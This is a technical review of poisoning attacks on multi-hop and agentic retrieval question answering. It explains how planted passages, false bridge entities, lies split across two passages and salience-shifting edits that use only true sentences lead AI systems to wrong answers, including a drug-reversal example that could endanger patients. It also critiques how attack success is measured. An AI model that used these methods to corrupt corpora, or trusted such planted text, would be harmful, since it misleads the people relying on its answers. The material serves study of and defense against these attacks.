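# Poisoning the Intermediate Steps of Multi-Hop and Agentic Retrieval Question Answering

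## Multi-hop questions, retrieval loops and planted passages

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions in which a language model reads passages from an outside collection of text before it writes its answer. The collection, or corpus, may hold encyclopedia articles, news reports, a company's documents or web pages. A program called the retriever ranks the passages by how well they fit a query and hands over the best few. The language model, in this role the generator, then answers from the question and those passages. Many retrievers turn the question and every passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts of similar meaning lie close together, and score each passage by how near its vector lies to the question's. Others, such as the long-established BM25, score by shared words. With Q for the question, D for the corpus and k for the number of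 passages kept, the method takes two lines:

E_k(Q, D) = the k passages in D that best match Q

answer = LLM(Q, E_k(Q, D))

Retrieval gives the model facts missing from its training data. It also gives anyone who can write to the corpus a way to influence the model, because the generator receives genuine and hostile passages together as plain text. A planted passage is text that an attacker adds to, or edits in, a corpus or website that the system searches.

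### Questions that take more than one lookup

Some questions need facts from two or more passages. One in HotpotQA, a widely used test set, asks for the founding year of the college that the 1971 Oklahoma State Cowboys, a football team, played for. A passage about the team gives the college, and a passage about the college gives the year:

1971 Oklahoma State Cowboys → Oklahoma State University → 1890

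Each arrow is a hop, one lookup in a chain where each lookup depends on the result of the previous one. Oklahoma State University is the bridge entity, which is the person, place or thing found at one hop and used to search at the next. The term comes from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), which gives the example of asking when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. A reader must identify Thom Yorke before looking up his birthday. A sub-answer is the answer to any hop's sub-question, whether or not it is an entity, so 1890 is also a sub-answer.

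Chains can be longer, and they can branch. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) treats a multi-hop question as a directed graph whose nodes are hops, with an arrow wherever a later hop relies critically on an earlier hop's output. One of its three-hop questions asks what currency people use where Billy Giles died. He died in Belfast, which is in Northern Ireland, where people use the pound sterling.

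The same paper gives a simple bound. If a model gets each hop right with probability p, independently of the others, it answers a k-hop question by the intended route with probability at most p^k. At p = 0.9, the bound is 81% for two hops, 73% for three and 66% for four. Long chains therefore often fail with no attacker present, which matters later for counting an attacker's successes.

### Three ways to search

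The simplest pipeline is single-step retrieval, which searches once with the user's question and writes one answer from the results. In the running example, it works only if the top k passages cover both the team and the university. That is likely here, since the team's name contains most of the university's name. It is much less likely for a question such as "When was the university where Sergei Tokarev was a professor founded?", which shares few words with a page on Moscow State University.

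Yang and colleagues measured the effect of this gap in 2018, using F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 100. On bridge questions, the baseline model scored 59 when given ten paragraphs that included the two it needed, but 30 when it had to find the paragraphs among more than five million from Wikipedia, using the question as the only query. On comparison questions, which usually name both entities, its score fell only from 55 to 51. Retrievers have improved a good deal since then, but a query still cannot include the name of a bridge entity that the system has not yet found.

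Multi-step retrieval runs several searches, with later queries depending on what earlier ones returned. One approach is question decomposition, in which a language model splits the question into one sub-question per hop and the system searches for each in turn. In the running example, the first sub-question would be which college the 1971 Oklahoma State Cowboys played for, and the second, with that answer filled in, would be when Oklahoma State University began. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) describes such a pipeline for MuSiQue, which extracts evidence hop by hop with BM25, carries the bridge entity forward, and checks each hop before certifying it. If the plan later fails, the system keeps the certified hops and rewrites only the rest, so a wrong bridge entity that passed the check would stay in place.

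The other way is a search agent, a language model that decides for itself what to search, when to search again and when to answer. It works in a loop. The model writes a thought about what it still needs, issues a search, reads the result (the observation) and starts over. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, trace this interleaving of reasoning and action to a method called ReAct, and they formalize the loop with a working memory M that begins as the user's question. At each step t the model picks an action on the basis of M_t, which may be a search, a reasoning step, a call to some other tool, or stopping. Whatever a search returns, the observation o_t, then joins the memory:

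M_{t+1} = M_t ∪ {o_t}

The next query depends on everything in M_{t+1}, planted text included.

Two published traces illustrate the loop. *From Evidence to Trajectory* (2025), which presents a method for producing worked examples for such agents, includes one that asks when the institute that owned *The Collegian* was founded. The model plans two steps and first searches only for the owner. Its instructions require full entity names in every query and forbid pronouns, so the name of the bridge entity passes directly into the next search. In *GRASP* (2026), an agent working on the Tokarev question has already identified Moscow State University, but the returned snippets omit the founding year and include a technological university in Siberia. The agent notes the gap, opens the full passage on Moscow State University and finds 1755. A one-shot system would have had to answer from the snippets.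 Deep research agents extend the same loop by planning many searches and writing a long report with citations.

### The three test sets

Most experiments on poisoning multi-hop systems take their questions from three public datasets. HotpotQA has 112,779 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. The questions were meant to need two hops, but the dataset's creators labelled 18,089 of them, about 16%, as mostly single-hop. 2WikiMultiHopQA, introduced in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), has 192,606 questions generated from templates over Wikipedia and the fact database Wikidata. Most of these need two paragraphs, but about a fifth need four, such as a question that compares the birth dates of two films' directors. *Locate Then Ask* (2022) therefore describes the dataset as having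 two to four hops. MuSiQue has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, made by joining existing single-hop questions. *ConRAG* (2026) counts 1,252 two-hop, 760 three-hop and 405 four-hop questions among the answerable ones in MuSiQue's validation set.

Multi-hop datasets differ in how strictly they require a system to follow every step of the chain. Yang and colleagues sorted 100 questions from HotpotQA's harder development and test sets by hand and found that 42 required finding a bridge entity first. Another 27 were comparisons, and 6 needed only one of the two paragraphs. Trivedi and colleagues describe a subtler shortcut in a HotpotQA question that asks, in effect, for the famous satirical novel by whoever wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The supplied paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model can answer without identifying Kurt Vonnegut. MuSiQue's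 builders screened out such cases. They masked the bridge entity in the later sub-question, gave the masked question and its context to a strong trained model, and dropped the pair of sub-questions if the model still found the answer. A single-hop model scores 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on the earlier datasets.

This matters when interpreting attack results. If a system can reach the last sub-answer without the bridge, corrupting the bridge may not change the final answer, and the system will look robust when it only took a shortcut. The running example may have the same problem, because its question contains "Oklahoma State".

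### What the attacker can and cannot do

Attackers in this literature can usually write to the corpus but do little else. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, assume that the attacker can put arbitrary text into the corpus by changing its sources, for instance by editing Wikipedia pages. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, add Reddit to the list of editable sources. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, limit the attacker further, to adding one new document per target question without deleting or changing existing ones. They leave open whether a given deployment allows even that, and a curated internal archive differs greatly from the open web in this respect.

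Nearly all the targeted attacks rely on the strong assumption that the attacker knows the exact wording of the target question. In the CorruptRAG attack of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker also knows the correct answer, on the reasoning that anyone can ask the system the question beforehand and read the reply. The attacker cannot see the corpus or the generator's parameters. In the "black-box" setting the attacker cannot see the retriever either, while in the "white-box" setting the attacker can read the retriever's parameters but not change them.

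In these studies, the attacker cannot change the user's question, the generator's instructions or the genuine passages retrieved alongside the planted one. Multi-step retrieval adds another unknown, because the system also writes its own queries, which the attacker never sees. How much this hampers the attacker depends on the chain. In the running example, an attacker who has worked out the chain will expect a search for the founding date of Oklahoma State University and can write a passage to match it.

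### Retrieved, then believed

A planted passage must meet two conditions. The retriever has to return it among the top k, and the generator has to base its answer on it rather than on the other passages. PoisonedRAG, which Zou, Geng, Wang and Jia published in 2024, made this split the standard way to think about these attacks. Each of its passages has one part that closely matches the target question, for the retriever, and another that supports the attacker's answer, for the generator. The attack worked largely because its planted passages outnumbered the relevant ones. It usually planted five per question, and the CorruptRAG study found that most of 50 questions from Natural Questions, a single-hop test set, had fewer than three relevant passages among the five retrieved.

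In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, an ordinary single-step retrieval system under black-box PoisonedRAG attack gave the attacker's answer on 81% of the target HotpotQA questions and the correct answer on 13%. After the researchers added more genuine passages containing the correct answer to the corpus, the attacker's share dropped to 20% and correct answers rose to 64%.

The experiments of Lu and colleagues show most clearly that a model can retrieve a planted passage without adopting its answer. They allowed each attack one passage per question. On HotpotQA, a PoisonedRAG passage ranked first for every question, yet four small models of 4 to 8 billion parameters adopted the attacker's answer on only 22% to 46% of them. The researchers' own passages, which present the false claim as a correction to the accepted record, ranked first on 71% of questions and succeeded on 74% to 80%. The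 ranking figures deserve little weight, because the corpus held just 200 genuine passages and the figures count any planted passage, even one written for a different question. Still, ranking first was evidently not enough by itself to make the models adopt the attacker's answer.

In a multi-hop chain, both conditions apply at every hop, each time to a different query, so the attacker can choose which hop to plant a passage for.

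A passage planted at the first hop would misstate which college the team played for. The first-hop query is close to the user's own question, which the attacker knows, so getting the passage retrieved is comparatively easy. If the model uses the wrong college, it next searches for that college and may take the wrong year from an accurate page about it.

Only chains of three or more hops have a middle hop. In the Billy Giles question, it is the step from Belfast to Northern Ireland, and a passage planted there would place Belfast somewhere else. The user's question mentions neither Belfast nor Northern Ireland, so the passage has to match a query that the system writes only after it answers the first hop correctly.

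An attacker who targets the last hop leaves the earlier steps intact and falsifies only the final answer. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the planted passage correctly tied the Cowboys to Oklahoma State University but gave the university a false founding year of 1955, and the model answered 1955. They chose the example by hand and did not keep its retrieval record, so it illustrates the method but does not show how often it works. In single-step retrieval, the passage needs to match the full question, but in a multi-step system it must match a short query about the university's origins and compete with pages that answer that query directly.

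### Counting an attack as a success

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked questions on which the attacker's goal is met. Across a set of N attacked questions it is

ASR = (number of questions on which the goal is met) / N

and both the goal and N vary from study to study. A targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong answer, such as 1955. An untargeted attack seeks any wrong answer. The HotpotQA result above shows how far the choice can move the number: 81% of answers matched the attacker's target, but 87% were something other than correct, the difference being refusals and other errors. Some studies treat forced refusal as a goal of its own, under the name denial of service.

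The attack success rate (ASR) of an untargeted attack is especially easy to inflate. If a system answers 60 of 100 three-hop questions correctly with nothing planted, its clean accuracy is 60%. When an attacker plants passages that the retriever never returns, the other 40 answers are still wrong, so counting wrong answers over all 100 questions gives an ASR of 40% for an attack that did nothing. If a working attack spoils 30 of the 60 correct answers, the same count gives 70%, although the attack spoiled only 50% of the correct answers. The distortion grows with the number of hops, because clean accuracy falls as p^k does. Comparing two-hop with four-hop questions this way could make longer chains look easier to poison when they are only harder to answer.

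An evaluation can avoid crediting an attack with errors the system already made by counting only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. This matters less for targeted attacks, because a system rarely gives the attacker's chosen answer without being attacked, but it does happen. Lu and colleagues therefore count a success only if the system gives the target answer after poisoning and did not give it before. However, they keep all 100 questions in the denominator, including any the system had already answered incorrectly.

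Even under the stricter rule, comparisons between pipelines need care. A search agent and a single-step system will answer different questions correctly, and the agent's set probably contains harder ones, so the fair comparison uses only the questions that both got right. Language models also vary from run to run, so a second clean run helps show how many correct answers would have changed without a planted passage.

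## Planting a false link to the wrong entity

An attacker who wants a wrong answer to the Cowboys question can falsify either of its two hops:

Last hop falsified: 1971 Oklahoma State Cowboys → Oklahoma State University → 1955

Bridge falsified: 1971 Oklahoma State Cowboys → University of Tulsa → 1894

Falsifying the last hop keeps the correct college but gives a false founding year for it. Falsifying the bridge instead introduces the false claim that the Cowboys played for the University of Tulsa, which was in fact founded in 1894.

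### The wrong year or the wrong college

In the 1955 example, from the ToxicRAG attack of Lu and colleagues, the planted passage acknowledges that older sources gave 1890, but claims that an audit of state documents overturned that date and lists official bodies that supposedly accept the new one. The university's genuine page still gives 1890 and will probably appear in the same results, so the passage has to give the model a reason to prefer the new date.

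Falsifying the last hop requires little else of the attacker. The passage can name any year, and it agrees with the genuine sources about the college, so it can work on both a single-step system and one that has already found the bridge. The attack's weakness is that the planted lie is also the final answer, so anyone who looks up when Oklahoma State University began will find the error at once.

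Falsifying the bridge puts the error one lookup earlier. The planted passage links the team to Tulsa and does not need to mention a year. The system then finds 1894 on an accurate page that the attacker never touched. Checking the final fact reveals no error, because Tulsa's own history and every other source confirm the year. To catch the mistake, someone would have to check which college the team played for.

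This concealment limits the attacker's choices, because the wrong answer has to be true of some real entity. The University of Oklahoma is the most tempting wrong college, but it also dates from 1890, so a link to it would leave the answer unchanged. An attacker who wanted the answer to be 1955 would need a college that really opened that year. The attack also relies on the system searching a second time. A single search with the user's question is unlikely to return a page about Tulsa, so a single-step system could answer 1894 only if the generator had memorized that date. Finally, the false link has to beat the genuine page about the team, which is hard when the team's name contains "Oklahoma State". The question about Sergei Tokarev's university would be an easier target, since nothing in its wording hints at Moscow State University.

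A false bridge is also wasted on a model that skips the bridge, and researchers showed several years ago that many question-answering models did.

### Decoys for models that skip a hop

*Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) studied models that receive ten paragraphs, two of which hold the evidence, with each HotpotQA question. One question asks what the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. A model is meant to identify the father as Peter Schmeichel and then find his title, "World's Best Goalkeeper". But only one of the ten paragraphs mentions an IFFHS vote in 1992, so a model can find the answer by matching those words, without working out who the father is. Jiang and Bansal found a shortcut like this in 26 of the 50 bridge questions they sampled.

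They then built documents to block the shortcut. They copied the paragraph that held the answer, swapped the answer for a similar one ("Goalkeeper" became "Defender"), and replaced the bridge entity with an unrelated title drawn at random. The copy now described something else, so a reader following the chain had no reason to use it. In 50 examples they checked by hand, the fake answer never contradicted the true one. Each added document replaced an irrelevant one, which kept the amount of text roughly constant.

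Some of these documents were absurd. One changed a description of Tata Consultancy Services, which is based in Mumbai, to describe an IT company named after a street circuit in Valencia and based in Delhi. The model's answer still changed from Mumbai to Delhi.

Adding four such documents for each paragraph that held the answer lowered the exact-match score of a strong model of the time from 42.3% to 26.7%. Exact match is the share of answers that agree word for word with the reference. In 96.3% of the cases where the model's answer changed from right to wrong, the new answer included text from an added document. The score of a version also trained to pick out the supporting sentences fell less, from 43.1% to 34.0%. Training on the decoys helped both versions, though neither had been exposed to any other kind of attack.

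Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering*, attacked one hop at a time. They kept the names in a question, changed the words that express one of its relations, added a fake answer, and inserted the resulting statement into every paragraph. One question asks which island lies 808 nautical miles northwest of the capital of Hawaii, and its reasoning chain runs from Hawaii to Honolulu to Laysan. They changed the direction and the unit of distance and used Guangzhou as the fake answer, and the model answered Guangzhou.

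DFGN, a model designed to move through a graph of entities one hop at a time, had the largest drop in exact match, from 55.9% to 25.6%. A simpler baseline kept 29.9% under the same attack. On questions that needed a bridge entity, DFGN fell from 54.8% to 16.4%. About half of the wrong predictions that Ding and colleagues examined repeated the fake answer.

Ding and colleagues also varied which part of the chain they altered. On bridge questions, DFGN scored 16.4% when they altered the first hop, 17.1% when they altered the second, and 28.5% when they altered both. A sentence that kept one hop intact was therefore a better decoy than one that kept neither. The 0.7-point difference between the first and second hops, on one model, is too small to support their interpretation that the model matched words at the second hop.

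Ding and colleagues' sentences lowered DFGN's exact match to 19.2%, compared with 38.9% for Jiang and Bansal's documents. The comparison is flawed, because it gives DFGN's clean score on the relevant questions as 65.3%, higher than the 54.8% and 52.2% the paper gives elsewhere for the two question types that make up that group. Ding and colleagues also don't report checking by hand that their statements left the true answer correct.

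Neither study involved retrieval or an attacker with access to a corpus, and the models are long out of date, but the logic still applies to planted passages. A model that matches words against the last sub-question can be misled by a passage about the wrong entity, with no false link needed. Training a model to follow the chain removes this weakness, but such a model will act on a false link, so false links probably matter more after the training.

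### A whole false chain in one passage

*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AuthChain, an attack on language models that read retrieved text. It plants a single passage per question, and that passage contains the whole chain. The paper argues that a lone passage usually fails because several genuine passages support the true answer, the model's own memory supports it too, and a passage with the question pasted into it reads unnaturally.

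AuthChain addresses these problems in stages. A language model breaks the target question into what it asks for, the entities it names and the relations between them, then writes a passage that gives the attacker's answer. Another model checks whether the passage covers every entity and relation, and sends it back for revision until it does, which took 1.3 rounds on average. AuthChain then adds a recent date and an institution that supposedly vouches for the answer. The finished passage answers the entire question by itself, which genuine pages seldom do for a multi-hop question.

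A bridge question does not name its bridge. AuthChain takes its entities from the question, so it does not need to know or falsify the true bridge. In the Cowboys case, the passage would need to cover the team, a college and a year, but the college it names could be right or wrong.

Chang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, a set of web search queries. They searched the full corpora and gave the generator five passages. They counted an attack as successful if the output contained the attacker's answer, and calculated success rates over all 100 questions. On HotpotQA, AuthChain succeeded on 85% to 90% of questions across six models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. A single PoisonedRAG passage succeeded on 49% to 69%, and HijackRAG, which plants an instruction to print the attacker's answer, succeeded on 22% to 77%.

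AuthChain's average was lower on the other two sets, at 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions. A passage with the whole chain may have an extra advantage when the true evidence is scattered, but the datasets differ in many other ways, and the study did not isolate the effect of scattered evidence.

In the ablations, the chain text and the authority text contributed fairly equally to the attack's success. On HotpotQA, the chain text alone succeeded on 62% to 79% of questions and the authority text alone on 66% to 82%, compared with 85% to 90% for the two together. On the other datasets, the chain text matters more for retrieval. On Natural Questions, it reached the top five for 93% of questions, compared with 65% for the authority text.

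Lu and colleagues ran their own version of AuthChain as a baseline, with a much smaller corpus, a different retriever and a stricter count of successes. On HotpotQA with Llama 3 8B, its success rate was 69%, compared with the 85% Chang and colleagues had reported. Lu and colleagues also got lower success rates for a single PoisonedRAG passage. AuthChain clearly beat PoisonedRAG in both studies, but its success rate evidently depends a good deal on the setup. With GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, it fell from 90% to 61% when Chang and colleagues placed three rounds of related conversation before the question.

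### A lie split across two passages

Some filters inspect retrieved passages one at a time, and a passage that contains the whole lie gives them something to find. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InceptionRAG*, divide the lie between two passages. One gives the wanted answer as an attribute of a stand-in entity, often an invented one. The other claims that the stand-in and the entity in the question have the same value for that attribute, and does not say what the value is:

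value(stand-in) = wanted answer

value(entity asked about) = value(stand-in)

therefore value(entity asked about) = wanted answer

In one example, the user asks how many episodes the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* has. One planted passage describes a series called *Seattle Fire* whose fourth season has 26 episodes. The other claims that the two series have the same number. The model combined the two passages and answered 26.

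This method would lengthen the chain in the Cowboys question. The planted pair would give an invented college a founding year of 1955 and claim that Oklahoma State University was founded in the same year as that college. The question's real bridge would stay intact, so this is last-hop falsification with an extra step, and checking the university's own page would still expose it.

A single search has to return both passages, so each one contains the target question and its keywords. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that each passage looks unrelated to the question when read alone. The attacker also ends each passage with a short line, using one to claim that the record is authoritative and the other to push the model to treat the two entities as interchangeable, which is close to planting an instruction. The attacker refines the wording of these lines by querying the target system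 and checking its answers.

Zhang and colleagues planted two passages per question and retrieved ten from the full corpus, which has 5.2 million passages for HotpotQA. An attack succeeded if the response contained the attacker's chosen answer or a listed paraphrase of it. The table gives the share of target questions on which the attack succeeded with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the generator and no defense.

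| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 32.3% | 76.2% | 51.3% |
| Planted instruction | 55.3% | 80.0% | 38.3% |
| InceptionRAG, two passages without added lines | 42.0% | 66.0% | 40.0% |
| InceptionRAG, same added lines for every question | 50.0% | 65.0% | 22.0% |
| InceptionRAG, lines tuned for each question | 88.0% | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The full attack beats every baseline, and its large gain came from tuning the added lines for each question separately, with up to 25 attempts against the victim system and a stop at the first success. On HotpotQA, the two passages that split the lie did worse on their own than PoisonedRAG and a plain planted instruction. Using one shared pair of added lines for every question barely changed the HotpotQA result and cut the MS-MARCO result almost in half. The baselines use fixed texts, and Zhang and colleagues do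 not describe giving them the same number of retries, so part of the margin probably comes from the extra attempts.

The paper gives the search for shared lines more credit than its results support. Based on one ablation, it credits the search with raising MS-MARCO success from 41.3%, with randomly chosen lines, to 83.3%. In the other ablation, the shared lines alone reach 22.0%, and success rises to 83.3% only when per-question tuning is added.

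The tuning also requires a good deal of access to the victim system. Finding the shared lines took 4,000 queries, and the per-question search added about two per target, for an average of roughly 42 queries per target across 100 targets. During tuning the attacker submits the two passages together with the question, so the system has to accept pasted text and allow that many queries.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning makes a model more vulnerable, because the model has to join the two passages itself. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded on 88.0% of questions with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46.0% with Llama 2 7B. The explanation is plausible, but the two models differ in much more than reasoning. The added lines also work better on models that follow instructions well, which larger models do better. A cleaner comparison uses the two passages without the added lines. In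 that test on HotpotQA, the attack succeeded more often with Grok 4 Fast Reasoning (61.3%) than with GPT-3.5 (51.3%), but less often than with Gemini 2.0 Flash (66.0%).

A defense designed for this attack has the generator answer from each passage separately and then takes a majority vote. The generator therefore never combines the two halves of the false claim, and the attack's success rates fell. However, accuracy on ordinary HotpotQA questions dropped markedly, because legitimate multi-hop questions also require combining passages.

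### What a false link has to overcome

ToxicRAG, AuthChain and InceptionRAG all plant the attacker's chosen answer, either in a single passage or in one of a pair. None of them relies on a false bridge that leads the system to a genuine page, so their success rates provide little direct evidence of how well that attack would work. They do provide some evidence of the obstacles it would face.

The attacker writes the passage before knowing how anyone will phrase the query, but rewording alone seems to matter little. For InceptionRAG, Zhang and colleagues generated five paraphrases of each target question, and the retriever still returned both planted passages 99.9% of the time. Chang and colleagues found that paraphrasing changed AuthChain's success rate on HotpotQA by at most five points, and with GPT-4 the rate rose from 86% to 91%.

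A paraphrase still covers the whole question, though, while the later queries of a multi-step system cover only part of it. All three studies searched once, with the user's question or a paraphrase of it, so none of them measured how much less effective a planted passage is against these partial queries. A false bridge at the first hop should lose the least effectiveness. The choice of retriever also matters. When Lu and colleagues tested different retrievers with the same generator, ToxicRAG's success on HotpotQA ranged from 55% to 70%.

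True passages are another obstacle for the attacker. Chang and colleagues tested their effect with 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval. They edited genuine documents to give a wrong answer and mixed them with unedited ones. When half the documents were unedited, the edited ones misled GPT-4o on 17.9% of questions. When three quarters were unedited, the figure fell to 2.5%. Adding AuthChain's false endorsements to the edited documents raised these figures to 55.5% and 46.1%.

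Splitting the lie did not help much against a filter that checks for contradictions. Zhang and colleagues tried one that keeps the largest set of passages that do not contradict one another. On HotpotQA, 85.5% of InceptionRAG's successful attacks survived it, compared with 86.6% of PoisonedRAG's. A false bridge can instead keep the contradiction out of the final step. The planted claim that the Cowboys played for Tulsa conflicts with the genuine team page at the first hop, but if the model accepts the claim, the second search returns pages about Tulsa that agree with one another. The model then doesn't see the conflict when it writes its answer, unless the system keeps the earlier results and checks them again.

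The model may also know the link already. The closest evidence is the experiment with 118 questions, because GPT-3.5 knew all the answers and Chang and colleagues assumed that GPT-4 and GPT-4o did too. But that experiment tests knowledge of the final answer rather than the link. A model can know that Oklahoma State fields the Cowboys, which would be enough to reject the Tulsa passage, without remembering when the university was founded. Memory protects less when the link is obscure, as with Tokarev's employer, and not at all when the facts are found only in a company's own files, though an outside attacker may find it harder to plant anything there.

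## Misdirecting a hop with true statements

A false bridge has to compete with the genuine page that contradicts it. An attacker can avoid this by using only true statements. *Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes edits that keep the facts on a page but change which of them stand out. The agent then takes the wrong entity from the page as the bridge and searches for that entity next.

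The assumed attacker is an ordinary contributor to a page the system already retrieves, such as a Wikipedia article or an entry in a company wiki. They can reorder and reword sentences, change the formatting and insert true sentences, up to a limit on how much of the page changes. They can also question the agent beforehand and watch what it searches for. They cannot add false claims or instructions, so a filter that looks for either has almost nothing to catch.

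### Choosing among the entities on a page

Binding is the model's choice of which entity in a retrieved text fills the slot the question asks about. A database finds the parent company of Merrill Lynch by following a stored link, but a language model has to work it out from prose that may name several companies. Authors usually put important facts early, in headings and in confident language, so a model that favors prominent facts will normally do well, but the attack makes the wrong fact prominent.

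Zhou and colleagues express this as a score for each candidate entity e on the page:

B(e) = α R(e) + β S(e)

R (relevance) is how well the entity's relation to the page's subject matches the slot. S (salience) is how prominent the text makes the entity through position, formatting, tone and closeness to the question's terms. Both run from 0 to 1, and α and β are the model's weights for them. The model picks the entity with the highest B.

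Now take the right entity and a decoy, which is a wrong entity on the same page that could plausibly fill the slot. Let ΔR be the right entity's lead in relevance and ΔS the decoy's lead in salience. Comparing the two scores shows that the model picks the decoy when

α ΔR < β ΔS

Suppose the two weights are equal and the right entity has a relevance of 0.9. A decoy with a relevance of 0.6 must then exceed the right entity's salience by more than 0.3. A decoy with a relevance of 0.2 must exceed it by more than 0.7, which a limited edit may not achieve.

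These numbers are invented, and no one has measured R or S inside a model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is a way of organizing the attack and don't claim that models compute it. The formula does suggest that a question is vulnerable only if the page names another entity of the right type in a similar role and the slot is loosely defined. "Predecessor company" leaves room for a wrong pick, while the official country code of a headquarters address leaves very little. The Cowboys question is a poor target by this test, because a page about a football season names the team's opponents, whose role is very different from that of the college that fields the team.

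### A drug and the wrong antidote

The attacker can make six kinds of edit. Two move a sentence, either one about the decoy to a prominent place or one about the right entity to an obscure place. Two add words that express certainty about the decoy or doubt about the right entity. The fifth uses formatting, such as bold type or a heading, to make the decoy stand out. The sixth adds a sentence that links the decoy to the subject of the question. This sentence must be true and backed by a source, and it must not claim that the decoy is the answer.

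Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about Pradaxa, a drug that prevents blood clots. It asks which agent reverses the drug's active ingredient:

Pradaxa → dabigatran → idarucizumab

The retrieved document also mentions warfarin, a different anticoagulant, which vitamin K counteracts. The attacker adds a true sentence connecting Pradaxa with warfarin, moves the sentence about warfarin and vitamin K to the top, and puts it in bold. Idarucizumab goes into a block of additional facts lower down, along with the statement that vitamin K does not affect dabigatran. The agent now follows the wrong drug:

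Pradaxa → warfarin → vitamin K

The second link is medically correct, so checking it would reveal no error, as with Tulsa's founding year. The answer could still harm someone. Boehringer Ingelheim, which makes Pradaxa, lists idarucizumab as the specific reversal agent for emergency surgery and life-threatening bleeding, and does not expect vitamin K to affect dabigatran. The edited page still contains the right answer and the fact that rules out the wrong one.

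Describing all six edits as preserving the truth is generous, because marking an established fact as merely reported leaves the sentence technically true but understates how certain the fact is.

### How often GPT-5.1 left the correct chain

To test the attack, Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark of 524 questions about finance and medicine, each with a three-hop chain. They mined the chains from Wikidata and attached the full Wikipedia page for each step. They kept a question only if at least two of three commercial models found both the intended route and the answer. The test set has 144 questions, half from each field, and each has at least two plausible decoys in its pages.

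The main victim was GPT-5.1 in a ReAct loop of reasoning and searching. It answered all 144 questions correctly by the intended route on the unedited pages, so the count of successful attacks includes no questions it already got wrong. A second model, Qwen3-Max, proposed one edit at a time, automatic checks rejected edits that broke the rules, and the victim tried the question again. This repeated until the attack succeeded or six rounds had passed. Edits could change up to 30% of the text but averaged 8.4%.

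An attack counted as successful if the agent read an edited page and then searched for any entity outside the correct chain. This happened on 120 of the 144 questions (83.3%). The agent searched for the attacker's chosen decoy on only 75 questions (52.1%). The final answer changed on 63.2% of questions, so some wrong searches did not change it.

In this main test, a simple lookup matched the agent's search term to page titles, so retrieval could hardly fail. Zhou and colleagues then reran the attack with BGE-M3, a retriever that compares vectors. The attack succeeded 68.1% of the time when the retriever returned one page, 75.0% with three and 81.9% with ten. The edits rarely pushed a page out of the results, as expected, since they leave most of its words unchanged. However, the retriever searched only the benchmark's own supporting pages, so the edited pages competed with far fewer pages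 than they would on the web.

The researchers also tested the same edited pages on four other model families and two other agent designs. The share of runs that left the correct chain ranged from 48.2% for Gemini 3 Flash in a ReAct loop to 68.3% for Qwen3-Max with structured tool calls.

### Decoys in similar roles

The scoring formula predicts that a decoy is more effective when its role resembles the correct entity's. Zhou and colleagues sorted the test questions into three groups of 48 by how similar the roles were. The attack succeeded on 95.8% of questions where the decoy had the same kind of role, 85.4% where the role was adjacent and 68.8% where it was distant.

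The order fits the prediction, but the test is weak. The three rates combine to exactly the 83.3% of the main result, so they count searches for any entity off the chain, including searches unrelated to the decoy used for the sorting. The lowest rate is also surprisingly high, because under the theory, decoys in unrelated roles should resist the attack however prominent they become.

A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of prominence. When the researchers changed only sentence order and tone, the agent picked a different entity on 19 of 50 development questions (38%). Presentation alone can mislead a model, though much less often than the full attack.

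Much of the difference probably comes from the linking sentence. The success rate dropped by 25.0 points when the attacker could not use it, by 15.2 points without formatting, and by 12.5 points without moving the decoy up. Zhou and colleagues class the linking sentence as a change in salience, but its purpose is to place the decoy in a role like the right entity's, which is close to their definition of relevance. The most effective edit seems to give the model a new reason to choose the decoy, so "salience" is a slightly misleading name for the attack.

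### What inflates the 83.3%

Every question had decoys by design, so the result shows how vulnerable such questions are but not how many ordinary questions have suitable decoys.

The attacker also tuned the edits on the system under test, with up to six rounds per question, so an attacker who cannot query the victim should expect rates closer to the transfer results. Even GPT-5.1 left the chain less often when it read the same pages in a different loop: 59.4% of the time with structured tool calls and 61.7% with Reflexion, in which the agent reviews its run and may revise it. The Reflexion rate is surprisingly low. It should have stayed close to 83%, because Zhou and colleagues describe the first pass as identical to ReAct, and a wrong search during that pass already counts as a success. Some of the wrong picks may not have recurred, even though the researchers set the model to always choose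 its most probable output.

The success rate also depends on how strict the automatic check on linking sentences is. At the setting Zhou and colleagues chose, the edits preserved the facts 97% of the time. A setting strict enough to preserve them every time lowered the success rate to 61.1%.

Some of the picks counted as wrong may have been correct. One of the paper's worked cases asks for the country of the stock exchange where the French insurer AXA is listed. The benchmark's answer is the United States, based on the New York Stock Exchange. After edits brought Euronext Paris to the front, the agent answered France, which Zhou and colleagues present as a successful attack. According to AXA's *Listings and market indices*, the company's shares trade on Euronext, and the American certificates that represent them left the New York exchange in March 2010, so the attack changed the agent's answer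 from an outdated one to a correct one.

Outright errors of this kind are probably rare, since reviewers accepted the answers to 97 of the 100 questions they checked. Ambiguity could be more common. A company can have several listings and a drug can have several makers, so a decoy with the same role as the right entity is sometimes a second right answer. Such cases would raise the 95.8% figure in particular.

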